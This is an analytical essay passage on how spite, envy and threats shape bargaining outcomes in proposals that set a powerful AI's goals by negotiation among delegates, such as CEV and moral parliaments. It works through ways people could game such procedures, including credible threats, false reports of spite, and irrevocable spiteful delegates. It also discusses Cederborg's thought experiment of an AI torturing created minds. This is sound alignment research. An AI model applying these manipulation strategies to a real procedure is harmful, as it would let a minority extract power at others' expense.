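Kohler (2012), in *Envy can promote more equal division in alternating-offer bargaining*, adds the envy part of Fehr and Schmidt's formula to Rubinstein's model. An envious player gets no pleasure from delay, because neither party is ahead while both have nothing. Envy still helps the respondent, because it makes his threat to refuse an uneven offer believable. If only Ben is envious, with α = 1, and δ is 0.9, Ann's share as proposer falls from 0.526 to 0.502. As long as both parties are equally patient, her share cannot fall below a half, however envious Ben is. The malicious respondent in Guha's model can push the proposer's share well below a half.

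Envy can also help the party that is ahead. If only Ann is envious, her share rises to 0.548, even though she gets more than Ben and so has nothing to envy. If she rejected the deal, Ben would make the next offer, and her envy would force him to offer her more. Both parties know this, so she can ask for more now. When both have α = 1, the effects of Ann's and Ben's envy nearly cancel, and she gets 0.513. In general, equally envious and equally patient parties settle between the equal split and Rubinstein's division.

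Feng, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Bargaining Game with Altruistic and Spiteful Preferences*, study players whose feelings toward each other depend partly on how they think the other is treating them. They confirm the direction of Guha's result that a player's share rises with his own spite and falls with his opponent's. Altruism has the opposite effect. They also report that a player's bargaining power falls with his own "altruistic and spiteful preferences". This is consistent with their finding about shares if a single number measures his attitude, from spite at the bottom to altruism at the top, but not if it means that spite itself weakens him.

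Feng and colleagues find that a friendlier attitude toward the opponent raises a player's share if he is by nature the more altruistic of the two, and lowers it if he is the less altruistic.

### Hidden preferences, reputation and a choice of partners

All these calculations assume that Ann knows how spiteful Ben is. Levine's *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* instead treats the weight a person puts on someone else's income as private information that varies across the population. Spite may then prevent deals without benefiting the spiteful person. Suppose Ann can make one final offer, and there is a 25% chance that Ben has s = 0.5 and a 75% chance that he is selfish. A selfish Ben would accept almost nothing, while a spiteful Ben would insist on at least a third. If Ann offers a third, she keeps 0.67 for certain. If she offers almost nothing, she has a 75% chance of keeping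 nearly the whole unit, for an average of about 0.75. She therefore makes the low offer, and if Ben is spiteful, he rejects it and they both get nothing.

If Ben could prove that he was spiteful, he would get his third. But proof may require a sacrifice when a selfish person would like to give the same impression. *Incomplete Information about Social Preferences Explains Equal Division and Delay in Bargaining*, another paper by Kohler, examines this problem for envy. An envious party may have to accept a delay that reduces its payoff to show that its envy is real. The parties may agree on an equal split with or without such a delay. Kohler reviews an experiment by Weg and colleagues in which bargainers accepted the opening demand in 48.6% to 75% of games, although Rubinstein's model predicts that they always will. Hidden preferences could explain the refusals, but mistakes would also cause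 some.

The models also treat the deal as the only one the parties will make. In ordinary life, people may avoid someone with a reputation for spite. With s = 0.5, Ben gets two thirds of a unit where a selfish person would get half. If his reputation loses him more than a quarter of his deals, he ends up with less in total than a selfish person. A single negotiation to set an AI's goals would offer no later deals to lose. Reputation would then restrain a spiteful person only if he feared consequences outside the negotiation, such as the anger of others who learned what his delegate had asked for.

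Spite can leave a bargainer worse off even within a single deal if others can choose their partners. Suppose Ann needs only one partner to produce the unit, and can choose between Ben and a selfish third person, Carla. Ann would get a third of the unit by dealing with Ben and half by dealing with Carla, so she chooses Carla. Ben gets nothing and resents what the other two have, so he values the outcome at −0.5. Kohler describes a model by Montero in which bargainers compete for partners and neither altruism nor spite is always an advantage. *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition* (Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr, 2008) reports experiments with a game in which one person proposes a division and another accepts or refuses it. Adding just one competitor greatly changed the offers that people accepted.

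Parties who share one AI cannot leave to bargain with someone else, but the voting rule can let some of them reach an agreement without the others. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) analyzes groups in which each member has a different payoff if the talks break down. When everyone must agree, members with a higher payoff from breakdown always get more. When fewer votes are enough, a higher payoff can leave a member worse off. According to a University of Nottingham summary of the research, such members demand more for their votes, so the others tend to form an agreement without them.

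Spite makes a failed negotiation easier to bear, much as a high payoff from breakdown would. A unanimity rule therefore rewards spiteful delegates, as in the example of the ten parties, while a majority rule gives the other delegates a reason to leave them out. But a majority rule also lets the others leave out a delegate who is hard to satisfy for a respectable reason, such as believing that most of the available deals are gravely wrong.

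### How far real bargainers respond

The models also assume that people exploit a strong fallback as fully as the theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) tested that assumption in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* Their subjects bargained over a sum of money against changing opponents. In each round, the experimenters randomly drew different disagreement payoffs for the two sides, and both sides knew the sum and both payoffs. In one version, they named their demands at the same time, and in another they bargained freely.

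The subjects responded only about half as much as theory predicts to changes in their own and their opponent's disagreement payoffs. In the Nash solution, an extra $10 in Ann's fallback adds $5 to her share, but by the experiment's estimate it would add only about $2.50. This weak response appeared in both versions, in early and late rounds, and under moderate changes in the stakes. Anbarci and Feltovich show that standard models of self-interested bargainers cannot explain it, even if the bargainers dislike risk. A model in which people make random errors had mixed success at best, but a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs could explain the main findings.

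If Ann and Ben are equally and linearly spiteful, the Nash solution responds to their fallbacks exactly as it does for selfish people. If only Ben is spiteful, Ann's share responds more than usual to her own fallback and less than usual to his. These differences average out when the experimenter pairs people at random, so linear spite cannot explain a general failure to respond, but envy can. If Ben is envious with α = 1, Ann's share stays at a half until her fallback reaches 0.25, and by the time her fallback is 0.4, her share has risen by 0.1 instead of 0.2. The exact match with the experiment is a coincidence of the numbers, but the weaker response has a general cause, which is that envy pulls the parties toward equality and spite by itself does not.

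Experiments with alternating offers also tend to produce fairly even divisions. Kohler uses data from Zwick and colleagues, who ended the bargaining at random after refusals instead of shrinking the sum. When the chance of continuing was one in six, Rubinstein's model predicted that the first proposer would get 85.7% of the money, but proposers asked for 54.8% on average. If envy alone explains the gap, α must be about 3.7. When the chance of continuing was nine in ten, proposers asked for slightly more than the model predicted, so there was no shortfall for envy to explain. Kohler points out that when bargainers are very patient, a small change in the observed division greatly changes the estimate of α.

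Shares like these are weak evidence about motives. If both players had spite of about 0.76 and no envy, the proposer would also ask for 54.8% when the chance of continuing was one in six. Each player would then give up a unit to destroy 1.3 of the other's, but the division alone couldn't distinguish them from two people who only dislike falling behind.

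## When the fallback is a randomly chosen dictator

In the examples so far, a breakdown could at worst leave Ann with nothing. It could be worse in Bostrom's parliament, where the delegates believe that a lottery will settle the vote. If the talks fail and they all vote for their own favourites, a group with 1% of the ballots expects a 1% chance of getting exactly what it wants. This disagreement point is called the random-dictator baseline. If the winner of the draw would use its power to hurt the others, the others have a reason to make concessions beforehand.

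### A few fanatics and everyone else

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg (2023) worked out where this could lead. He criticizes a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in which Yudkowsky extends the parliament to all living people. Cederborg sets aside all technical difficulties by assuming that each person's delegate represents that person perfectly. The delegates vote once, on which successor AI to build.

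In his thought experiment, a tiny number of fanatics consider everyone else a heretic and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. They aren't bluffing. This is a moral conviction, like the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell. But they would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. Delegates on both sides think that even a few votes have some chance of deciding the outcome, and without a deal the fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum. If most heretics consider a small chance of the maximum worse than a large chance of the lesser punishment, their delegates will agree to vote for the lesser one, which then gets nearly all the votes and wins.

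The lesser punishment could still be appalling. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible. It then torments those minds for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The heretics accept this only because a clever enough AI could devise something far worse.

Suppose, for illustration, that the heretics value the world they would choose at 1, a world that does them neither good nor harm at 0, and the maximum punishment at −10,000. If the fanatics are 1% of the population, the fallback is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −99.01 to the heretics, so they would accept any certain punishment no worse than −99. On a scale from their worst outcome to their best, a world at −99 is 99% of the way up, which is why Cederborg says they would count in the negotiation as almost indifferent between the lesser punishment and the world they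 wanted.

The heretics will accept a world worse than 0 only if the maximum punishment is more than 99 times as bad as their preferred world is good. With one fanatic in a million, it has to be about a million times as bad. Cederborg thinks it very safe to assume that a powerful AI could devise something bad enough. But the punishment must also be that bad according to people's preferences, as the delegates represent them, and beyond some point people may no longer count a worse torment as much worse. The multiple can be much lower in smaller groups. A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggested an example with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. The sadist then has a one-in-five chance of being chosen, which lowers the multiple to 4.

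The thought experiment also leaves open how severe the agreed punishment would be. Suppose the fanatics care only about punishment, and a punishment four times as severe is only twice as good to them. They would then accept a guaranteed punishment of 1 in place of their 1% chance of 10,000, and both sides would gain from any punishment between 1 and 99. The Nash solution, with equal weight for each person, is about 1.9. That is much closer to the fanatics' minimum than to the heretics' limit, but for 99% of the population, the resulting world would still be nearly twice as bad as their preferred world would have been good.

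Fanatics who refuse to compromise do worse. If a fanatic's preferences are the exact reverse of the heretics', he rejects any certain punishment below 99.01 and they reject any above it, so no deal benefits both. The delegates then vote for their own favourites. Because the parliament never holds the lottery, the heretics win with 99% of the ballots. The fanatics in Cederborg's example get their way because they are willing to settle and because the heretics' delegates fear a draw that will not take place. If the draw did take place, the uncompromising fanatics would have a 1% chance of inflicting the maximum punishment.

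The parliament is less dangerous in its original setting, where one person weighs several moral theories. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg concedes that a moral theory could require the AI to harm another theory, and that such a theory would dominate the parliament. But it would be very surprising if an ordinary person took such a theory seriously. By contrast, he considers it certain that some people among billions will want to hurt others.

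### How much one percent could take

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in the note he added to Arbital in 2023. He supposes that spoilants make up 1% of the population and would create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared with nothing. The others' fallback is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than nothing. He concludes that the 1% could demand control of all resources in return for doing no harm, and so "steal the entire future".

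The figure of −0.01 shows what the others would accept if they had no better offer, but they may have to concede far less. To estimate how much, suppose that the spiteful 1% will settle for a share y of all resources, which they value at y, and that the others value the remainder at 1 − y. A spiteful dictator would value being dictator at 1 and do the others a harm of H. The fallback is therefore worth 0.01 to the spiteful and 0.99 − 0.01H to the others. The spiteful gain from any y above 0.01, and the others gain from any y below 0.01 + 0.01H, so the two sides have a surplus of 0.01H to divide.

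If the spiteful can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, they keep the whole surplus and y = 0.01 + 0.01H. At H = 100, y is 1.01, slightly more than everything, as in Yudkowsky's note. If the two blocs bargain as equals, they split the surplus evenly and y = 0.01 + 0.005H, or 0.51 at H = 100. If each person has equal weight in the Nash solution, the spiteful get 1% of the surplus and y = 0.01 + 0.0001H. At H = 100 this is 0.02, twice the share they would get in proportion to their numbers.

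| Harm, H | The spiteful take the whole surplus | Two blocs split it equally | Equal weight for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.011 |
| 100 | everything | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | everything | everything | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | everything | everything | everything |

Giving every bloc equal weight is hard to defend, because a group could then gain power by splitting into several blocs. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that weighting blocs by size removes this problem, since two identical blocs, each with half the weight, have the same effect as one bloc with all of it. With that weighting and Yudkowsky's numbers, the spiteful can double their share but can't take the whole future.

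In every column, though, even where the gain is small, the spiteful get more as H rises, until there is nothing left to give them. Cederborg gives the example of Bill, who believes that everyone else deserves to suffer, and writes that "the more harm Bill wants to inflict, the more power he will get". If Bill wanted to inflict only a minor harm, he could ask for only a minor concession.

The figure of 0.02 also depends on the odd assumption that spiteful people would be as happy to own everything and hurt nobody as to own everything and inflict Hell on the others. If they value harm for its own sake, they will want more in exchange for giving it up. Suppose they subtract s times the others' satisfaction from the value of their own share, with s = 0.5. Given a 1% chance of inflicting a harm of H = 100, they would now refuse any share below 0.34. With equal weight for each person, they get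 0.35. At that level of spite, once H is above 297, even owning everything would not satisfy them, and they would hold out for a deal that included some actual harm, as in Cederborg's lesser punishment.

The calculation also treats the other 99% as a single bloc that wants the same thing. Suppose there are 100 people, one of them spiteful but willing to settle for resources, and that each of the other 99 would keep everything if chosen. Each of the 99 then has only a 1% chance of owning everything and still faces a 1% chance of Hell. If each of them considers Hell 100 times as bad as owning everything would be good, the Nash solution gives the spiteful person all the resources. If they consider Hell only 100 times as bad as an equal share would be good, he gets 0.02 of the resources again. The size of the concession therefore depends heavily on which good Hell is being compared with.

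Yudkowsky agrees with Cederborg that this is reason enough not to start from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who could miss the problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition.

### Letting the largest bloc win

The simplest repair is to drop the lottery and tell the delegates that the option with the most votes will win. A group of 1% then has nothing to threaten anyone with, but a majority can ignore what the minority wants. Cederborg considers AIs that follow the Condorcet criterion, a standard condition in voting theory which says that an option must win if it would beat every other option in a one-to-one vote. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and, other things being equal, would quite like the AI to hurt the remaining 49% as much as possible. Any AI that satisfies the criterion would then hurt the 49% as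 much as it could.

A proposal to hurt the minority can win the vote even if the majority barely cares about it, for example if each person in the majority gains 0.001 units of utility and each person in the minority loses 100. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would deter a majority that cared so little, and a constitution would limit what the winners could do. Cederborg argues that a sufficiently powerful AI could carry out the persecution at no risk or sacrifice to the majority.

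If the lottery were restored, this majority would give up the idea, because it would face a 49% chance that the minority's favourite won, and the minority would have no reason to take the majority's wishes into account. The lottery gives minorities the protection that Newberry and Ord wanted, so it works well against a large, mildly spiteful group but badly against a small, intensely spiteful one.

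In a population of billions, a majority is unlikely to agree about everything. But a looser coalition could do similar damage if its members traded votes and some of them wanted to hurt outsiders. Requiring two thirds of the votes would make such a coalition harder to form. Requiring everyone's consent would prevent it, but would also let each spiteful delegate demand concessions in exchange for not using their veto.

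### Allowing only improvements for everyone

Another proposal lets the random dictator choose only a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off than they would have been without the AI. A fanatic who won the draw could not choose Hell, so the heretics would not have to make concessions to avoid it.

Cederborg agrees that this removes the fanatics' advantage, but argues that it also removes every option, because in a large enough group anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make things worse for someone. Two members of the group are enough to cause this. One believes that a world shaped by an AI that leaves heretics unpunished is worse than a world with no such AI, and no payment would change his mind. The other is a heretic who refuses to be punished. Whatever the AI does about the heretic, one of them will be worse off by his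 own standards.

In the post's discussion, a commenter replied that most hostile people would accept a trade. For example, an AI might be able to make 20 cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic, who dislikes each cake a heretic receives as much as he likes a cake of his own. If the AI gives the fanatic 11 cakes and the heretics one each, the fanatic gains 11 and loses 9, so all ten are better off. The division is unfair, but nobody is tortured. This reply is correct for ordinary spite as long as there is enough to share and few enough people are spiteful, but it does not help with a fanatic who will not trade.

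Extrapolation might remove the fanatic's objection. He already lives in a world where heretics go unpunished, and he may tolerate plenty of trade that benefits them. If he learned how the universe really came about, he might find that "heresy" no longer meant anything. A defender of Cederborg's claim can answer that the fanatic's objection may not rest on a factual mistake. Someone can simply care about who determines the fate of the world and regard an AI that neglects its duty to punish as the wrong ruler. One such person is enough to block an agreement. If a million people began with this view and extrapolation changed the minds of all but one in 10,000, a hundred vetoes would remain.

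This answer works best if people change their minds independently. If they all hold the view for the same mistaken reason, correcting it would change all their minds together. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but in either case a rule is fragile if it fails when one person in eight billion keeps an unusual conviction.

One suggested revision compares each option with what would happen if the AI already existed but did nothing. The fanatic could then no longer object to the AI's existence. If somebody vetoed every action, the AI would stay idle, which is far better than Hell. Its builders would probably try another design, though, and they might be tempted to ignore the most extreme vetoes. The most stubborn people whose vetoes still counted could then demand the most.

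### Adding up everyone's satisfaction

An AI could also skip bargaining and choose the outcome with the highest total satisfaction. It would first have to put everyone's values on a common scale, or one person could outweigh the rest by using larger numbers. One method rescales each person's values to have the same variance, which measures how widely the values spread across the available options. Newberry and Ord describe such adjustments to moral theories as attempts to give each theory an equal say.

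Cederborg shows how this can go wrong with a person who finds exactly one outcome acceptable and considers all the others equally bad. Suppose there are N options. An ordinary person likes half of them and dislikes the other half, so rescaling puts the good options 2 units above the bad ones. The single-minded person's values differ for only one option, so the method has to stretch that difference to about √N units to bring their variance up to the common level. With a million options, his favourite is 1,000 units above the rest, and he can outvote almost 500 ordinary people who all dislike it. With about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, he could outvote eight billion.

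That many options is plausible when the choice is among all possible successor AIs or all the ways of reorganizing the world. An ordinary person has a great many nearly perfect options, since small changes to a good world leave it good. The single-minded person has only one, and he gets it even if everyone else considers it the worst possible outcome. He doesn't have to be spiteful for this to happen, but the method does nothing to stop him if he is. Cederborg says two related ways of rescaling have the same flaw.

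The result depends on counting every option equally. If the method gave the person's favourite option a hundredth of the total weight, that option would score only about 10 units above the rest, and six ordinary people could block it. The designers would then have to justify their choice of weights, and that choice could decide who wins.

### A fallback without deliberate harm

The spiteful get extra resources in the calculation of y because H appears in the others' fallback. A fallback that contains no deliberate harm would remove H. However, some of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's alternatives to the random dictator are worse.

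If the fallback gave each party its worst available result, the others would be at −H with certainty. At H = 100, the spiteful would then get everything, even with equal weight for each person. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also suggest a version that considers only efficient outcomes, in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. If a spiteful dictator would be just as happy to own everything without hurting anyone, Hell is inefficient, so this version excludes it and y falls to 0.01. But if he values the harm itself, giving it up would make him worse off, so Hell is efficient and stays in the fallback.

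"Doing nothing" is a safer fallback. If both sides get nothing when the talks fail, the spiteful who will settle for resources get 0.01, however much harm they would like to do. With s = 0.5, though, they get 0.34, because they would enjoy seeing a breakdown deprive everyone else of the whole future. This is almost as much as the 0.35 they get under the random dictator with H = 100. With H = 10, the random dictator would give them only 0.044, because the others would probably win the draw and so they would expect little from a breakdown.

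A third possibility is for each party to fall back on its own share of the resources. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss a similar idea for donors, who can split their money among charities in proportion to their confidence in the moral theories that recommend each one. With people in place of moral theories, the spiteful 1% would control 1% of the resources if the talks failed, and the others 99%. If no one may use their share to hurt anyone else, the spiteful have nothing to threaten the others with.

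The table compares these fallbacks at H = 100, with equal weight for each person.

| If the talks fail | Share of the spiteful 1% if resources fully satisfy them | Their share if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A random dictator decides | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Each party gets its worst available result | everything | everything |
| Nobody gets anything | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Each controls a proportional share, harm allowed | 0.02 | 0.35 |
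| Each controls a proportional share, harm forbidden | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The rows for proportional shares differ because of what Yudkowsky calls "negative skew", the assumption that an enemy can do 100 units of harm with the resources that a friend needs to do one unit of good. If the spiteful may spend their 1% on harm, the others' fallback is 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, the same as under the lottery. Replacing the lottery with a guaranteed division of resources therefore improves the others' fallback only if the spiteful are also banned from spending their share on harm.

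Even with the ban, the spiteful would take more than their share of any gains from cooperation. If pooling everyone's portions raised the total by a fifth, a selfish 1% would get 0.012, while a 1% with s = 0.5 would get about 0.08. The extra compensates them for their displeasure at seeing the others prosper. Spite ordinarily has this effect in bargaining, but under the ban the effect no longer grows with the harm they would like to do.

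The ban also needs a definition of deliberate harm, which the fanatics would dispute, since they regard punishing heretics as justice. Cederborg's own solution restricts which preferences about a person the AI may take into account, and gives that person a say in the restriction. He believes an AI that simply does what a group wants cannot offer this protection. His example is Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to go on being someone who enjoys it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him, all of them feel as strongly about it as he does, and nobody cares about autonomy or objects to the method. An AI that does what the group wants will therefore change Dave.

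Who has to make an offer in a negotiation depends on the fallback. If the AI would change Dave should the talks fail, he would have to offer the others something to let him keep his habit, but if it would leave him alone, they would have to offer him something to give it up.

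## Threats, pretended spite and the choice of delegates

Cederborg's fanatics really do want to hurt the heretics, and would do so if they won the draw, even though nobody would be left to bargain with. A selfish person can demand the same concessions by threatening harm that she has no wish to do. The two are hard to tell apart during the talks, but the difference is easy to see once a negotiation has failed for good. A spiteful Ann still wants to hurt Ben if she gives up little enough by doing so, while a selfish Ann no longer has a reason to. A rule that made threats useless would therefore stop the selfish Ann from making them, but it would not change what the spiteful Ann wants.

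### Choosing the threat first

The bargaining problems so far took the fallback as given, but Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the parties choose it. Each party first commits, independently of the other, to what it will do if the talks fail. These commitments determine the disagreement point, and the parties receive the Nash solution for that point. Each party chooses its threat to get a better deal, and the parties carry out their threats only if the talks fail. The model assumes that the players can make irrevocable threats as well as enforceable agreements (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*).

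Suppose Ann and Ben, both selfish, have 10 units to divide. If all they can do is walk away, a breakdown leaves both with nothing and they take 5 each. Now let Ann commit to an act that would cost her 1 and Ben 6. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −6), so a deal that gives Ann x is a gain of x + 1 for her and 16 − x for Ben. The product

(x + 1)(16 − x)

is zero at x = −1 and x = 16 and peaks midway, at x = 7.5. Ann's share rises from 5 to 7.5 although she has no spite at all.

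More generally, if a breakdown would leave Ann with d₁ and Ben with d₂, she gets (10 + d₁ − d₂)/2, as long as that lies between 0 and 10. A threat raises her share by half the difference between Ben's loss and her own. Threatening an act that would make them lose 3 each gains her nothing. Threatening one that would make her lose 4 and Ben 10 would bring her share to 8, so she prefers it, even though carrying it out would leave both of them worse off than carrying out the milder threat. A completely selfish bargainer therefore threatens the act that maximizes d₁ − d₂, which is the same act a strongly spiteful person with s = 1 would choose for its own sake.

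Ben may have threats too. If he can commit to the mirror image of Ann's act, a breakdown leaves each of them at −7 and the agreed division returns to 5 each. But each party then loses 12 units if the negotiation fails, compared with 5 without threats. If misunderstandings ruin one negotiation in twenty, the average loss per party rises from 0.25 to 0.6. Neither party can safely give up its threat alone, because it would then get only 2.5.

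Some theorists think that the power to do harm matters even more than this. In Esteban and Sákovics, *Endogenous bargaining power*, two siblings who dislike each other have to split 10 euros. If they went to court, lawyers' fees and other costs would waste 7 euros, the sibling with the better lawyer would get 2 and the other 1. The Nash solution divides the 7 equally and gives them 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics have the siblings concede the 2 and the 1 to each other and go on arguing about the remaining 7, where the same two-to-one advantage applies. Repeating this step leads to 6.67 and 3.33. The stronger sibling ends up 1.67 above an equal share instead of 0.5, so on this theory people have much more reason to prepare for a fight they hope to avoid.

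### Making a threat believable

Ann gets 7.5 only if she cannot change her mind. Once the talks have failed, the harmful act would lower her payoff by 1 and bring her nothing in return, so a selfish Ann would not go through with it. If Ben knows this, he treats the fallback as (0, 0) and she gets 5.

Spite makes Ann's threat credible. A spiteful Ann loses 1 by carrying out the threat but values Ben's loss at 6s, so she will do it whenever s is above 1/6, which is only mild spite. Nobody has to bind her to the threat, because she would want to carry it out anyway.

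Her spite also raises her share directly, as it did in the examples with a fixed fallback. She values a deal at x − s(10 − x) and a breakdown followed by the act at −1 + 6s, and the Nash solution gives her

x = ½ [16 + (16s − 1)/(1 + s)],

up to the limit of 10. The table shows her share when Ben is selfish and knows her attitude.

| Ann's spite, s | She has no harmful act | She has the act but cannot commit to it | She can commit to the act |
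|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.45 | 5.45 | 8.27 |
| 0.2 | 5.83 | 8.92 | 8.92 |
| 0.5 | 6.67 | 10 | 10 |

In the third column, her share jumps from 5.71 to 8.71 as s passes 1/6, and from about s = 0.42 she gets everything. A small difference in attitude would hardly matter in a simple division, but it decides most of the outcome once she can do damage while losing little herself.

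Later work shows that Nash's result depends heavily on the assumption that parties can commit to their threats. *Commitments to threat strategies in Nash bargaining* (1993) examines three versions of the model in which the parties choose whether to commit. The result is essentially Nash's with two parties, but not with more. In *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, Houba and Bolt (1997) put the threats into a model of alternating offers with some risk of breakdown, and their results differed from the standard ones. They could recover the standard results by adding assumptions, which they take as a sign that the standard analysis had made those assumptions implicitly. The calculation that gives 7.5 is therefore most reliable for two parties who can bind themselves, and unreliable for a negotiation among millions.

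A selfish Ann may not need perfect commitment, though, if Ben is even slightly unsure what kind of person she is. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, study two equally patient parties who keep affecting each other's payoffs while they bargain and can sign a binding contract at any time. Each party has a small chance of being a "behavioral" type that follows a fixed strategy regardless of its interests. One such type demands the share that Nash's threat model gives it, accepts nothing less, and carries out the threat the model recommends in every round until the other side gives in.

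A rational Ann can imitate this type. In the example, if the amounts were payoffs per round, she would demand 7.5 and keep hurting Ben at a cost to herself until he conceded. Abreu and Pearce prove that imitation guarantees her almost all of that share as the chance that anyone is really so stubborn approaches zero. Even if Ben is nearly certain that she is pretending, he can do best by giving way quickly. If that chance were exactly zero, their model would allow almost any efficient division. Abreu and Pearce (2015), *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, add that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated dealings than in Nash's original setting.

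### Lying to the procedure

Imitating spite face to face takes some acting skill. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. A man who comes to the door and threatens to stab himself unless he gets $10 is more likely to be paid if he looks deranged. Ann would not need to act under a procedure that works from stated preferences, because she would only have to report a false value of s.

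Economists have studied lies of this kind for ordinary preferences, and their results are fairly reassuring. In that setting, a party can gain by lying about how quickly its satisfaction levels off. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 10 units of a good. Ann values x units at √x, so each extra unit means less to her than the last, while Ben values every unit equally. Ann has more to fear from losing the deal than Ben does, so the Nash solution gives her only 3.33 units. If she claims to value every unit equally, she gets 5. Crawford and Varian (1979) found in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* that this is her best report whatever Ben says. The same holds for Ben, so when the parties divide a single good, both claim to value every unit equally and each gets half.

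*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) shows that when there are several goods to divide, the parties' lies can lead to the division they would reach by starting with equal budgets and trading at market prices, subject to a technical constraint. That division depends on their true preferences. It is also fair in the sense that neither party would want to swap bundles, since each could have bought the other's with the same budget.

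These results do not carry over to spite, because the models restrict which preferences a party can falsely report. Sobel's parties may report only utility functions that rise with what they receive, but less steeply as they receive more. A party that gets nothing is therefore equally badly off whether the talks fail or the other side takes everything. By claiming spite, Ann would instead be saying that she prefers a breakdown, in which nobody gets anything, to a deal in which Ben gets everything. If the procedure accepts her claim and Ben truthfully reports that he is selfish, she gets 7.5 by claiming s = 1, the same as by committing to hurt him, and 9 by claiming s = 4.

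When both parties can lie about spite, their lies no longer cancel. If Ann claims s and Ben claims t, a deal is possible only if s × t is no more than 1, as with real spite, so Ann does best to claim 1/t. She should claim 4 and take 8 units if Ben claims 0.25, but claim 0.25 and take 2 if he claims 4. In either case, neither can gain by changing only their own claim, and the procedure gives them no way to know which case they are in. If both claim 4, the procedure finds no acceptable deal and they get nothing, although two honest and selfish people would have got 5 each.

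### Sending someone more spiteful

If Ann cannot lie convincingly, she might find a negotiator who really dislikes Ben. Suppose her delegate wants the best for her but subtracts half of whatever Ben gets. Bargaining according to his own preferences, he gets her 6.67 units. Ann does not share his dislike of Ben, so the extra 1.67 units are entirely a gain to her. If she also puts him in charge of the harmful act, a delegate with s = 0.2 can get her 8.92 units, because he would actually carry out the act.

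The arrangement fails if she can dismiss the delegate, because Ben would then let the talks collapse and wait for her to come back with a more reasonable offer. She has to give the delegate authority she cannot take back, and Ben has to know it. This makes a spiteful delegate more dangerous than a false report. If both parties send delegates with an s above 1, no division satisfies both delegates. The principals would happily take half each, but by then neither can step in to accept it.

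The way delegates are chosen in a negotiation over an AI's goals would affect this temptation. If people could pick their own delegates or write their instructions, they would have a reason to choose harsh ones, and even a decent person might do so to keep up with the others. If the system assigned each person a delegate that represented them exactly, people would instead be tempted to influence what the delegate found when it examined their values.

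### When the AI can read true preferences

If the AI knows what each person really wants and shares the relevant facts with every delegate, a false claim of spite achieves nothing. A selfish person's threat is also empty unless she has bound herself to it outside the negotiation. The AI would also undermine the strategy of Abreu and Pearce's imitator if it could establish that she was not one of the stubborn types, since her strategy relies on others being unsure.

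People who are truly spiteful gain from the same accuracy. The AI's reading would prove their spite without their having to sacrifice anything, so they would no longer lose deals because others mistook them for selfish. An accurate procedure therefore prevents bluffing but leaves truly spiteful people with their full bargaining advantage.

That gives a selfish person a reason to become spiteful before the reading takes place. In the simple division, an s of 0.5 would raise Ann's share from 5 to 6.67. By her new standards the extra would only offset her dislike of Ben's share, so she would gain only by her earlier, selfish standards. The change may also appeal to someone who can shape her attitudes and wants her to get more, such as a parent or the leader of a political movement. Few adults can decide to hate a neighbour, but a community can teach its children to if it knows about the reading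 far enough ahead.

Becoming spiteful is both more rewarding and more dangerous in a larger group. If ten selfish people share one unit equally and one of them acquires an s of just 0.1 toward each of the others, his share rises from 0.1 to 0.18. If all ten do so, each gets 0.1 again but values the deal at only 0.01, because each subtracts 0.1 times the others' combined share of 0.9. With slightly more spite, they would exceed the limit for a group of ten and no deal would be possible.

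Using people's values as they stood before anyone announced the procedure would remove most of the incentive to cultivate hatred for a bigger share, if the AI could reconstruct those values. Extrapolation might also help, because a man who worked himself into hatred for this reason might give it up once he thought clearly about where it came from. But his daughter, raised to share that hatred, didn't adopt it to gain anything, and it might look to a delegate like any other sincere conviction.

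Threats made outside the negotiation need a different remedy, because people can bind themselves to do damage without changing their preferences. If the designers fix the fallback in advance, such threats are pointless within the procedure, since nothing Ann prepares will change it. The designers could also calculate the fallback from the available outcomes. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, does this for two parties whose problem has no natural disagreement point, such as roommates who must go on living together whether or not they agree on the house rules. His method chooses a deal and a reference outcome together, picking the pair that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains from the reference outcome to the deal. It meets conditions much like those used to derive the ordinary Nash solution.

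If Ann's harmful act is among the possible outcomes, the method selects (−1, −6) as the reference outcome and gives her 7.5 of the 10 units. She gets the full benefit of a threat she never made, because the calculation treats the damage as the alternative to a deal. If the designers leave the harmful act out of the possible outcomes, the reference outcome is (0, 0) and the method divides the units equally. Calculating the reference outcome removes people's reason to make threats, but it can still reward their capacity to do harm.

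### How training could make an AI spiteful

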